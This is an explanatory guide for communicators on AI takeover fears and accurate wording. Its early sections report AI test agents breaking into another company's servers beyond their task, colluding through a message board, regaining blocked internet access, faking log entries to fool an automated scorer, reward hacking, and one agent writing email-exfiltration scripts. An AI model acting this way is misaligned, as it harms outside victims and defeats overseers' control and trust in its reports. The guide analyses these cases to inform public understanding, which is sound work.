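An attack in July showed that AI agents can do serious harm without a person directing them. Hundreds of agents divided the work, found previously unknown security flaws and broke into a company that had real defences. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

Gaining lasting power over human affairs would take much more. A system would have to keep control of computers, money and electricity while people tried to take them back, and it would have to persuade or force people to do the work it couldn't do itself. No published test or incident shows an AI system managing this. The July agents also often undermined their own efforts. Some wrecked their own runs in experiments, and others wrongly claimed, from hardly any data, that they could predict when their computers would reset. In the days that Wijk and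 colleagues examined, the agents looked for a general method of fooling the scorer but never found one.

The broadest official judgement comes from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led and more than 100 experts wrote. Its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations (Inside Privacy, 2026). The report concluded in February that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working on their own. The breach five months later doesn't refute this conclusion, since OpenAI regained control, but it shows that the improvement was real and had practical consequences.

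Researchers and companies disagree about how quickly the remaining gap will close. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months using a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His company builds such systems, so he makes this forecast with inside knowledge but also with an interest in how powerful they seem. A botnet of that size would still not amount to ruling people, but it would make it much less reassuring to say that current systems aren't capable enough. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to take over, so nobody can say how far today's systems are from that point.

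### Behaviour against people's wishes

Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach, and found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined it because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious. Earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's own account of the breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This was a reasonable reading of what Hugging Face could see from outside.

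Carreira may well be right that the agents were seeking information and had no interest in destroying anything. But a communicator who says the agents didn't know they were breaking the rules is repeating an early account that later evidence contradicts.

The agents also used deception. In roughly 7% of the records, Wijk and colleagues found faked entries that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. All the fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but successful deceptions would be the hardest to find, and the investigators acknowledge that they may have missed some.

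Nobody told the agents to behave like this. OpenAI traced the behaviour to training, in which some tasks accidentally had loopholes or were impossible, and agents earned rewards for getting round the obstacles. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, copied the hidden original and received credit. Cheating became more common as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company judged the breach as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it) as of security.

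People disagree about whether any of this is the start of a grab for power. Researchers who expect a takeover have long argued that a system will tend to collect access and resources because these help with almost any goal. The July agents fit this prediction rather well. They started with a puzzle about a software flaw and ended up collecting passwords and administrator rights. But they were trying to pass a test, and their reasoning shows no sign of a plan to keep power afterwards. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents blamed maintenance or an overloaded server and decided to wait until the service came back.

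No one knows whether the same agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left that question out, and the company had already locked away the main model, so the investigators couldn't test it in new situations. The Decoder reports that shortly before the agreement, METR had called for investigators to be allowed to run such tests, interview staff and search training data.

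Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In October, about 40 agents in an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), published by andreyex.ru, a Russian site relaying the security outlet BleepingComputer, reports that the researchers had deliberately set an impossible task and told the agents never to give up. Any retelling should include that detail, because the experiment shows how far agents may go when people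 push them, which is different from what they do on routine tasks such as summarising a meeting. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

Counts of such cases vary widely. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to at least 80 cases in which agents acted out of bounds, according to the Czech news report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations as the state has presented them. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These might include both break-ins and models looking up answers they were supposed to work out. Without a breakdown by severity, neither number shows how many cases resembled the one in July.

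### Access to real systems

People already give AI agents routine access to email accounts, code and company servers. In July the agents also gained access that nobody had meant to give them, partly by using passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. Human intruders have exploited that sort of carelessness for decades.

The products that most people use run under tighter restrictions than the July test did. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its public products. This finding is useful to share with someone who is afraid of the chatbot on their phone. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and a risk one hundredth the size can still matter if millions of people run agents every day.

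In November, many Americans wondered whether something had already got into the systems they depend on. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. One stranded traveller interviewed for the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is everything just broken?* (2026) asked whether the cause was a cyberattack and said, "We don't have control over a lot of this stuff". Three days later, Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" could be responsible (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, *Newsweek*, 2026).

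Mullin named neither the expert nor any AI program, and Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence. Investigators had already found more ordinary explanations. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, and said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. The air traffic problem began after a contractor installed a new router, and about 1,000 connection attempts every few seconds overwhelmed old equipment. Investigators hadn't yet worked out exactly why the router caused this. A careful speaker would say that the findings so far suggest AI wasn't the cause, while acknowledging that the final report could differ.

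The outages show how helpless people are when a system they depend on stops working, but they don't support a fear of secret machine rule. If hospitals or banks came to rely on AI agents in the same way, switching the agents off could do serious harm even if they obeyed the command. Such dependence is closer to the gradual takeover Samuel Butler imagined, in which people hand over access themselves. According to heise, the International AI Safety Report lists threats to human autonomy among its systemic risks. It is unclear how much essential infrastructure already depends on AI agents, and communicators should say so if asked.

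### Noticing and stopping

OpenAI had more than two months of warning. Its agents began leaving one another notes in the shared service in May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen agents using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym test. They said the run did not need to be stopped. After the shared service crashed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. A day later, agents had a new way to exchange messages and had regained access to the internet.

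Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. Employees had seen parts of the problem, but the people with authority to stop it hadn't connected those parts.

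Stopping the agents was much easier than noticing them. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their runs, delete the 22 administrator accounts they had created and rebuild the servers they had got into. The agents didn't prevent any of this. But a system would be much harder to shut down if it had copied itself to computers elsewhere, or if a country's hospitals couldn't do without it.

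Nobody can promise that people will notice the next breakout in time. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubted better security alone would solve this. In an essay published in December by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. The known incidents can't settle whether people will notice the next one in time, because they include only those that somebody noticed.

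Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers what happened in July a loss of control. He told the Hindustan Times summit in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. A United Nations scientific panel, which published its first report in September, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. What happened in July fits that definition because the constraints failed. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, which requires that people have no clear path back to control. A speaker can fairly describe it to a general audience as "a partial and temporary loss of control", provided they add that it was very far from a takeover.

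### What a company means by "very low"

Anthropic publishes unusually explicit judgements of the risk that its models will do harm on their own initiative. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible". For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) said in May that catastrophic risks from releasing the model remained low "given our current mitigations". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying signs compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose risk the company had also rated very low.

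In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review, thezvi highlights Anthropic's statement that the risk from Opus 5 is "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a model from earlier in the year. The label "very low" has stayed the same while the risk has grown, and like "moderate risk" in an opinion poll, it has no number attached.

These judgements are worth quoting because Anthropic has tested its models far more closely than outsiders can, though it also sells them. Its conclusions rest partly on tests, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. The conclusions also apply to particular models with particular safeguards, whereas the July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to sell. It is therefore accurate to write that "Anthropic judged in July that the risk from Opus 5 was very low", but not that "AI companies have found that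 their systems are safe".

OpenAI described the breach as an outlier that took a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That may be true of the full attack, but the combination looks less rare than it did in August. OpenAI's own timeline shows agents with impossible tasks improvising messages as early as May, and the experiment that reached Epoch AI's website in October again involved an impossible task and persistent agents.

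### Hype, normal technology or emergency

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of AI taking over is part of the sales pitch. They say a language model strings together plausible text without understanding it. In their view, companies gain from warnings that their products might conquer the world, because a product that dangerous sounds powerful and worth investing in. They also argue that lawmakers who worry about an imaginary takeover neglect the people whom real systems already harm, such as workers under automated surveillance or families denied benefits by a faulty program.

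The November outages are good evidence for part of Bender and Hanna's argument. A cabinet secretary speculated about superintelligence on television when the findings pointed to ageing equipment and a router. Amodei's warning about the internet is also a claim about how powerful his industry's products are. But the July breach wasn't a publicity stunt. Hugging Face, a victim of the breach, disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's report documents weeks of embarrassing mistakes. Whether a model understands anything makes little difference to the owner of the 41 servers. Bender and Hanna's argument is a reason to distrust how companies describe their systems and to ask who benefits, but the incidents still happened.

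Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take AI's abilities more seriously but still reject the idea of an approaching takeover. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends on what people let it control. They argue that institutions can therefore keep AI in check, even if its values are imperfect, by limiting access, monitoring what systems do and requiring human approval for important actions.

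Much of what happened in July fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents got in through software flaws and exposed passwords, and people got them out by cancelling passwords and rebuilding servers. OpenAI afterwards advised giving each program as little access as possible and using several independent layers of defence, which is long-standing security advice. A court will now consider whether the company was negligent. Still, their argument relies on institutions responding well enough, and OpenAI had weeks of warnings. The slow spread of AI through the economy, which gives everyone else time to adapt, didn't protect anyone either, because the agents broke out of a laboratory before the main model was released. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laboratories are institutions too and can learn, but it is too early to tell whether they have.

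Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a model can end up with drives nobody chose, because training rewards results and different drives can produce the same results. In their view, a superintelligence with such drives would have no reason to keep people alive and would be too capable for them to stop. People usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody would survive to study this one. Geoffrey Hinton is less certain of disaster but shares the worry. He points out that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones, and that an agent free to choose its own intermediate steps may find that gaining control helps with nearly all of them.

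Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training has held up well. OpenAI rewarded results and got agents that cheated, gathered access and cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. People who took the alarm seriously in 2025 would have been less surprised by the July events. The rest of the argument goes well beyond the evidence. The July agents sought a passing score, and people stopped them by cutting off their access and ending their runs. Yudkowsky and Soares would correctly reply that shutting down weak systems proves nothing about strong ones, but this also means that the July events can't confirm their prediction that everyone will die. That prediction depends on superintelligence being possible, on developers building it before anyone knows how to control it, and on its unintended drives being deadly. Each of these is a serious possibility, but evidence from current systems doesn't establish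 any of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor best describe the AI systems people use in late 2026, but the alarmed researchers give the best reason not to promise the public that this description will still be accurate in five years. Researchers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe vary widely, partly because they disagree about how well the behaviour of today's systems predicts that of much more capable ones.

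### Ten common fears

In the table below, a fear is "contradicted" if the evidence on current systems goes against it, "supported" if that evidence shows it happening, and "open" if nobody can settle it yet. Nobody can rule out a hidden AI system, so the first verdict is based on the known breakouts having been visible and short-lived. Support for the fear that agents break rules doesn't make a takeover likely, because a takeover would require all four conditions to hold at once.

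| Fear | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI already runs things in secret" | Contradicted | Even the July agents, with their unusually wide access, left traces that Hugging Face found, and lost that access within days. |
| "AI caused the November 2026 outages" | Contradicted by the findings so far | The FAA found no evidence of AI involvement, and Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect. |
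| "AI systems hate us" | Contradicted | The July agents' recorded reasoning was about passing a test and helping other agents. |
| "The public version of ChatGPT hacked a company" | Contradicted | The agents ran in an internal test, mostly on an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, took part with fewer safeguards. |
| "Nobody can switch off today's AI systems" | Contradicted | OpenAI shut down the July agents and the models behind the attack, although it found one saved version late. |
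| "Agents have acted outside their instructions" | Supported | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised this as outside their task. |
| "A company might not notice its agents breaking out" | Supported | OpenAI had signs from May onwards, and connected its agents to the attack a week after it had ended. |
| "A future system could not be shut down" | Open | People have stopped current agents, but this shows little about more capable systems or ones that essential services depend on. |
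| "We will hand over so many decisions that we can't take them back" | Open | People are giving agents more access, but it is unclear how much essential infrastructure depends on them. |
| "AI will definitely take over by 2030" | Open, but the certainty is unfounded | No current system meets all four conditions, and nobody knows whether or when one will. |

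## Choosing accurate words

Careful wording is worth the trouble because it keeps false claims out of a text, but it probably won't calm anyone by itself. Critics of AI coverage plausibly argue that describing software as if it were a person who "thinks", "wants" or "hallucinates" misleads people and sometimes frightens them. But in the most direct test of this argument, from 2026, replacing such words with drier ones made little or no immediate difference to readers' opinions.

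### The case against "thinks" and "wants"

Anthropomorphic language describes an AI system as if it had human traits. Critics object to it because readers apply what they know about human wants to the system. Someone who wants a thing tends to keep wanting it, looks for ways to get it and resents anyone who stands in the way. A writer who says that a chatbot "wants to help" may mean only that developers trained it to produce helpful answers, but a reader could easily imagine that it has the persistence and resentment of a person too.

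Words normally used for humans can also make people trust AI systems too much. A patient who hears that a chatbot "understands" symptoms may decide not to see a doctor. When a model produces false information, people usually say it "hallucinates". Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote *The AI Con*, has criticised the word for suggesting that a model perceives things. It also makes the errors sound like a passing illness, although a language model (an AI model trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT) produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

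*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects criticisms from earlier work of describing AI in human terms. Some critics think exaggerated descriptions feed fears about jobs or influence decisions such as whether the police should use facial recognition. Others worry that children, elderly people and people who are ill will rely too heavily on a system that seems human. Most of these critics assumed that describing AI in human terms changes how readers see it, and few had run an experiment to check.

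### Changing only the words

Hou and her colleagues at New York University and Boston University ran a study between January and May 2026. They recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of text, and then answered more questions. The researchers kept the 815 people who passed a test of whether they had understood the text.

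Four of the five groups read a calm explanation of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each explanation with the same content. One version used verbs that people normally use about one another and made the AI the one that acts. The other avoided both. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

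The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society.

When an ordinary significance test finds no effect, either the wording has no effect or the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two assumptions predict the results. The first assumption was that wording makes no difference, and the second was that it makes some difference, probably a modest one. If people's answers were seven times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, the Bayes factor would be 7 in favour of no effect. Hou and colleagues treated Bayes factors below 3 as inconclusive, from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

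| Comparison | Loss of control | Safety testing | AI's impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like against plain wording, both technologies | 7.1 for no effect | 8.0 for no effect | 8.2 for no effect |
| Human-like against plain wording, language models only | 1.9 for no effect (inconclusive) | 3.1 for no effect | 6.6 for no effect |
| Human-like against plain wording, recommendation systems only | 4.9 for no effect | 6.1 for no effect | 5.3 for no effect |
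| "Doomsday" text, before against after | 1.5 for no change (inconclusive) | 37 for a change | About 147,000 for a change |

When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the other, whether AI would match human teachers. People also blamed users, developers and the AI in similar proportions whichever version they had read, which counts against the idea that human-like wording leads people to blame developers less.

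The result most relevant to fear of takeover is also one of the weakest. Among people who read about language models, human-like wording had an inconclusive effect on beliefs about loss of control. Relative to their earlier answers, readers of the human-like version scored about 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale than readers of the plain version. Critics of human-like language would expect a difference in that direction, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

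The evidence for "no effect" also depends on how large an effect the researchers were looking for. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as small but meaningful. When they halved that figure, the evidence on loss of control among readers of the recommendation-system texts dropped from 4.9 to 2.6, which is below their threshold. The experiment gives good reason to doubt large immediate effects, but it could have missed tiny ones.

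The fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. One was a news feature on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and another described an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened blackmail. Hou and colleagues called this the "Doomsday" text and included it to check whether a single sitting could change anyone's mind. Reading it lowered people's view of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, which is surprising because the text was about that danger.

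The questions may explain some of this. Hou and colleagues asked about control differently before and after the reading to avoid repeating themselves. Participants first saw mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later saw harsher ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The Doomsday text may therefore have raised concern about control while the harsher statements hid the rise. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their own earlier ones, so their analysis can't show whether this happened.

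The Doomsday articles differed from the explanations in both content and language. The content more likely caused the shifts, since changing the language alone did so little. The short sample that Hou and colleagues print from these articles warns that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", without using verbs like "thinks" or "wants". An editor could remove every human-like verb from such a passage without making it less frightening.

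The experiment took one sitting, which lasted 38 minutes on average. Reading "the AI decided" every day for five years might affect someone in ways that such a short experiment can't detect. The participants were younger than American adults as a whole, with a median age of 37, and 89% had already used a chatbot, so many of them probably had settled opinions. Because the explanations were deliberately neutral, the results may not apply to words such as "escaped" in a news story about a break-in.

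### Why a label can matter more than a verb

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) found that the noun used for decision-making software affected how people perceived it, including how complex they thought it was, and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it. They tested ten terms that researchers had used for much the same kind of software, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In a study of 397 people, they asked how complex, controllable and human-like the thing behind each term seemed, and whether it or a person would be better at tasks such as medical diagnosis. In a study of 622 people, they put different terms into the same short stories about software making decisions at work, such as whom to hire.

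In 2024, Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender tested descriptions rather than labels. According to Hou and colleagues, the team found that human-like language made no overall difference to people's trust in AI products, though the effect may depend on the product and the wording. The null result is more convincing because Bender is one of the best-known critics of such language.

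These findings can all be true. Langer and colleagues gave people little information besides the term, so the term was the main clue to what the software was. Hou's readers had several pages of explanation, to which one verb adds little. The nouns also differ more in meaning than the verbs do. "Robot" and "computer program" bring different objects to mind, whereas "the model answers" and "the model outputs an answer" describe the same event. A label could also more plausibly change how complex a system seems than whether someone thinks humanity will lose control of AI. Timing may also have mattered, because Langer and colleagues published before ChatGPT gave most people some experience of their own with AI.

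Labels therefore need the most care where they appear with little context, as in a survey question, a consent form or a headline. Langer and colleagues warn that people could choose terms strategically. A health service might, for example, call its new chatbot a "computer program", hoping this sounds less threatening than "AI". The phrase would be true, but it would encourage patients to think that somebody wrote out every step the chatbot takes, the same misunderstanding that is behind the old slogan that computers do only what they are told.

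### Accuracy as the reason

Accurate verbs matter even though verbs hardly affect fear, because a false sentence still misinforms people. Someone who reads that AI agents "escaped" in July 2026 will probably conclude that the agents are still at large. If that person was already quite worried, a survey may record no change in fear, but they now believe something untrue and may repeat it.

Exact wording also requires the writer to learn the facts. To replace "escaped", the writer has to find out where the agents were running, what they reached and who cut them off. A frightened listener is likely to ask the same questions, and a speaker who knows the answers will be much more helpful than one who has only learned to avoid the word.

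Exact sentences are longer and duller. In conversation, it is fine to say that a chatbot "thinks" Paris is in Germany, because nobody will be misled and anyone who is puzzled can ask. Exact wording matters more in writing about loss of control, where readers may be trying to work out whether the system has aims of its own.

### When mechanical wording misleads

In late September 2026, the Associated Press Stylebook, a guide many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists not to describe AI in human terms. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reported the reminder and the angry reaction from people in the AI industry. The Stylebook advised against saying that AI models "think", "feel", "want" or "understand", according to iXBT's Russian-language article *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026).

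Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic objected that a style guide shouldn't make such confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that current systems plainly do think and understand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made the more modest point that people can use mental words as a convenient description of behaviour without claiming that anything is conscious. He noted that the AP's own review of a *Transformers* film had described the robot Optimus Prime in human terms. All three work for companies that gain when AI seems impressive, but Shevlin's point would hold whoever made it. Chess players have said for decades that the computer "wants" to trade queens, without meaning that it has feelings.

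The AP's advice is a good default for news, because readers can't ask the journalist what a word meant. But writers who have only a list of verbs to avoid still need to find replacements. iXBT suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with the more neutral claim that the system "correctly interprets" the request, but interpreting is as human an activity as understanding.

Mechanical wording can be less accurate than human wording. In July, OpenAI's agents faked entries in their records. A writer avoiding human verbs might report that "the system produced inaccurate logs", which sounds like a clerical error. A better version would be "The agent faked entries in its records. According to its recorded reasoning, the aim was to fool the test's automated scorer." This describes the behavior and the evidence for a purpose, and leaves open whether the agent experienced anything.

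Hou and colleagues also made the AI in their texts seem less human by describing it as a tool instead of an actor. An editor can accurately change "AI is creating adverts" to "companies use AI to create adverts". But the same edit to a sentence about the July break-in would produce "OpenAI used AI agents to attack Hugging Face", which wrongly accuses the company of ordering the attack. An honest account has to include both that nobody told the agents to attack and that OpenAI had trained them, switched off some of their safeguards and left them running.

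Writers can say without further justification that an agent copied a file, sent a message or used a stolen password, because an observer with full access to the computers could have seen it do so. That observer couldn't have seen the agent want something, so a writer who thinks "wanted" is the right word should give evidence for it, such as the agent's recorded reasoning or the same behaviour under different conditions. Writers should avoid "hated" and "felt trapped" because no comparable evidence supports them.

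### The US government's "super intelligence"

In September 2026, the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and the administration told its agencies to make the change. Researchers use almost the same word for something that doesn't exist yet.

President Trump announced the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. An email sent the same day told staff in one State Department bureau to switch terms, according to the Associated Press story *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'* (Boston 25 News). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents,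 as far as the law permits (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported that the State Department later extended the rule to emails, speeches and official titles (*State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*).

IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) reports that Trump's order on the word "AI" covers only the executive branch, so companies, newspapers and the public can still use whatever term they like. It would therefore be wrong to say that the United States has banned the word, even though Trump promised on 27 October to ban it "in all relevant documents, and everything else" (Silverman, *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*, 2026).

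The order didn't change what the law covers either. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" for now has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". That meaning includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so the new name applies to simple software as well as to the most capable models. Trump gave his science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, but only Congress can put one into law.

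The White House told Silverman that the name reflects "the full promise and opportunities" of the technology. Several academics disagreed in the press. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, as saying that the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as calling it "just marketing". It is unclear whether the new name reassures people or alarms them. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence may find it impressive, but anyone who has read warnings about AI takeover knows it as the name for the technology those warnings say will kill everyone.

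Confusion is the more immediate problem. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban the development of superintelligence. Because federal agencies are now supposed to call AI "super intelligence," the bill could sound like a ban on all AI. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said "super intelligence" could be responsible for the email and air traffic failures. He may have meant only AI, but some viewers must have thought he meant a machine more capable than any human being.

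Even officials have used the terms inconsistently. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release, the spelling researchers use for the hypothetical kind. The National Institutes of Health more helpfully posted banners warning visitors that they might see both the old and new terms.

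Writers outside the government can keep saying "AI". If they quote an official who says "super intelligence", they should add that this is the US government's term for AI, or ask the official which meaning they intended. Government communicators who have to use the new term can define it at first mention and describe the hypothetical kind of super intelligence in full. Pollsters also need to be careful, because a question about "super intelligence" may not measure the same opinion as last year's question about AI.

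### Better words for common terms

Some words do harm mainly because they are vague. For example, Tom's Hardware refers to "numerous security incidents involving AI going rogue", which could mean anything from a break-in at another company to an agent deleting the wrong folder. The replacements below are longer because they include information that the original wording leaves out. They are examples, and are accurate only when they fit the facts of the incident.

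| Term | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" | Suggests an obedient system that turned against its makers, and leaves out what it did. | "The agents broke into another company's servers, which was outside their task." |
| "Escaped" | Suggests that the system is now running somewhere beyond anyone's reach. | "The agents reached outside servers while still running on OpenAI's computers." |
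| "Superintelligence" | Names a hypothetical system, but the US government now uses nearly the same word for all AI. | The name of the actual model, or "a hypothetical system that exceeds people at nearly every mental task". |
| "Algorithm" | Suggests that a person wrote every step. | "AI model" for the trained program, and "training algorithm" for the procedure that produced it. |
| "Thinks" | Suggests an inner life that nobody has established. | "Generates text that works through the problem." |
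| "Wants" | Suggests a lasting desire, and perhaps resentment when people frustrate it. | "Tends to", or "its developers trained it to". |
| "Hallucinates" | Suggests perception and a passing illness. | "Produces false information." |
| "Lied" | Claims an intention without giving the evidence. "Made an error" may be just as misleading. | "Gave the tester false records", followed by any evidence of a purpose. |
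| "The AI decided" | Hides the people who let the system act. | "The bank's AI model rejected the loan, and no employee checked it." |
| "Out of control" | Leaves out how far people lost control, and for how long. | "Its operators could not stop it for two hours." |
| "AI", as if it were one thing | Suggests that every system has the same abilities and aims. | The name of the product, the company and the task. |

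The following invented news paragraph about the July break-in contains several of these terms:

> A rogue AI swarm escaped from OpenAI's lab in July and went on a hacking spree. The superintelligent agents decided they had had enough of human rules, plotted in secret and seized another company's servers. Now the algorithms want more power, and nobody can stop them.

An accurate version might read:

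> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and the agents exchanged messages and reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Their recorded reasoning was about passing the test. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the test a week later, after discovering that the agents were its own.

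Most of the improvement comes from correcting the facts. The agents weren't superintelligent, their records show no plan to gain power over people, and OpenAI did stop them. Changing the verbs would not have fixed those errors. The accurate version also includes OpenAI's delay, which some readers will find more worrying than the swarm.

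## Explaining what an AI system can and cannot do

An accurate explanation of AI's limits includes which system has the limit and when and how it was tested. Without those details, a true statement can become false within months. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50% on a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can solve, and by September another model had scored 62.7%.

It is much less certain that a good explanation makes people less afraid. People who know more about AI seem to fear it slightly less, but the research that found this didn't involve teaching anyone about AI, so it can't show that teaching would reduce fear.

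### Five things to include

A claim like "AI can't reason" is almost impossible to check, because it doesn't mention a system or a task. An explanation that people can check, and later correct, has five parts:

1. Name the system and give the date. A product name such as "ChatGPT" may not be enough, because companies often replace the model behind it.
2. Say how the system produces its output. Two or three sentences will do, as long as they separate what the model generates from what other software does with it.
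3. Give one task that it does and one that it fails. AI systems are often good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy, so a single example gives a lopsided picture.
4. Give the conditions of the test, including who ran it, which tools the system could use and whether anyone helped.
5. Say what would make the statement out of date, such as a new model or a repeat of the test with better tools.

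A chatbot's reply comes from a language model, which calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the conversation so far. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" will have a very high probability. The software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this loop checks the reply against the facts, although many chatbots also search the web and add the results to the text the model works from.

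Suppose a city council has put a chatbot on its website, and some residents are afraid that it will start making decisions about their housing benefit. A council employee could test it in an afternoon and publish something like this (the figures are invented):
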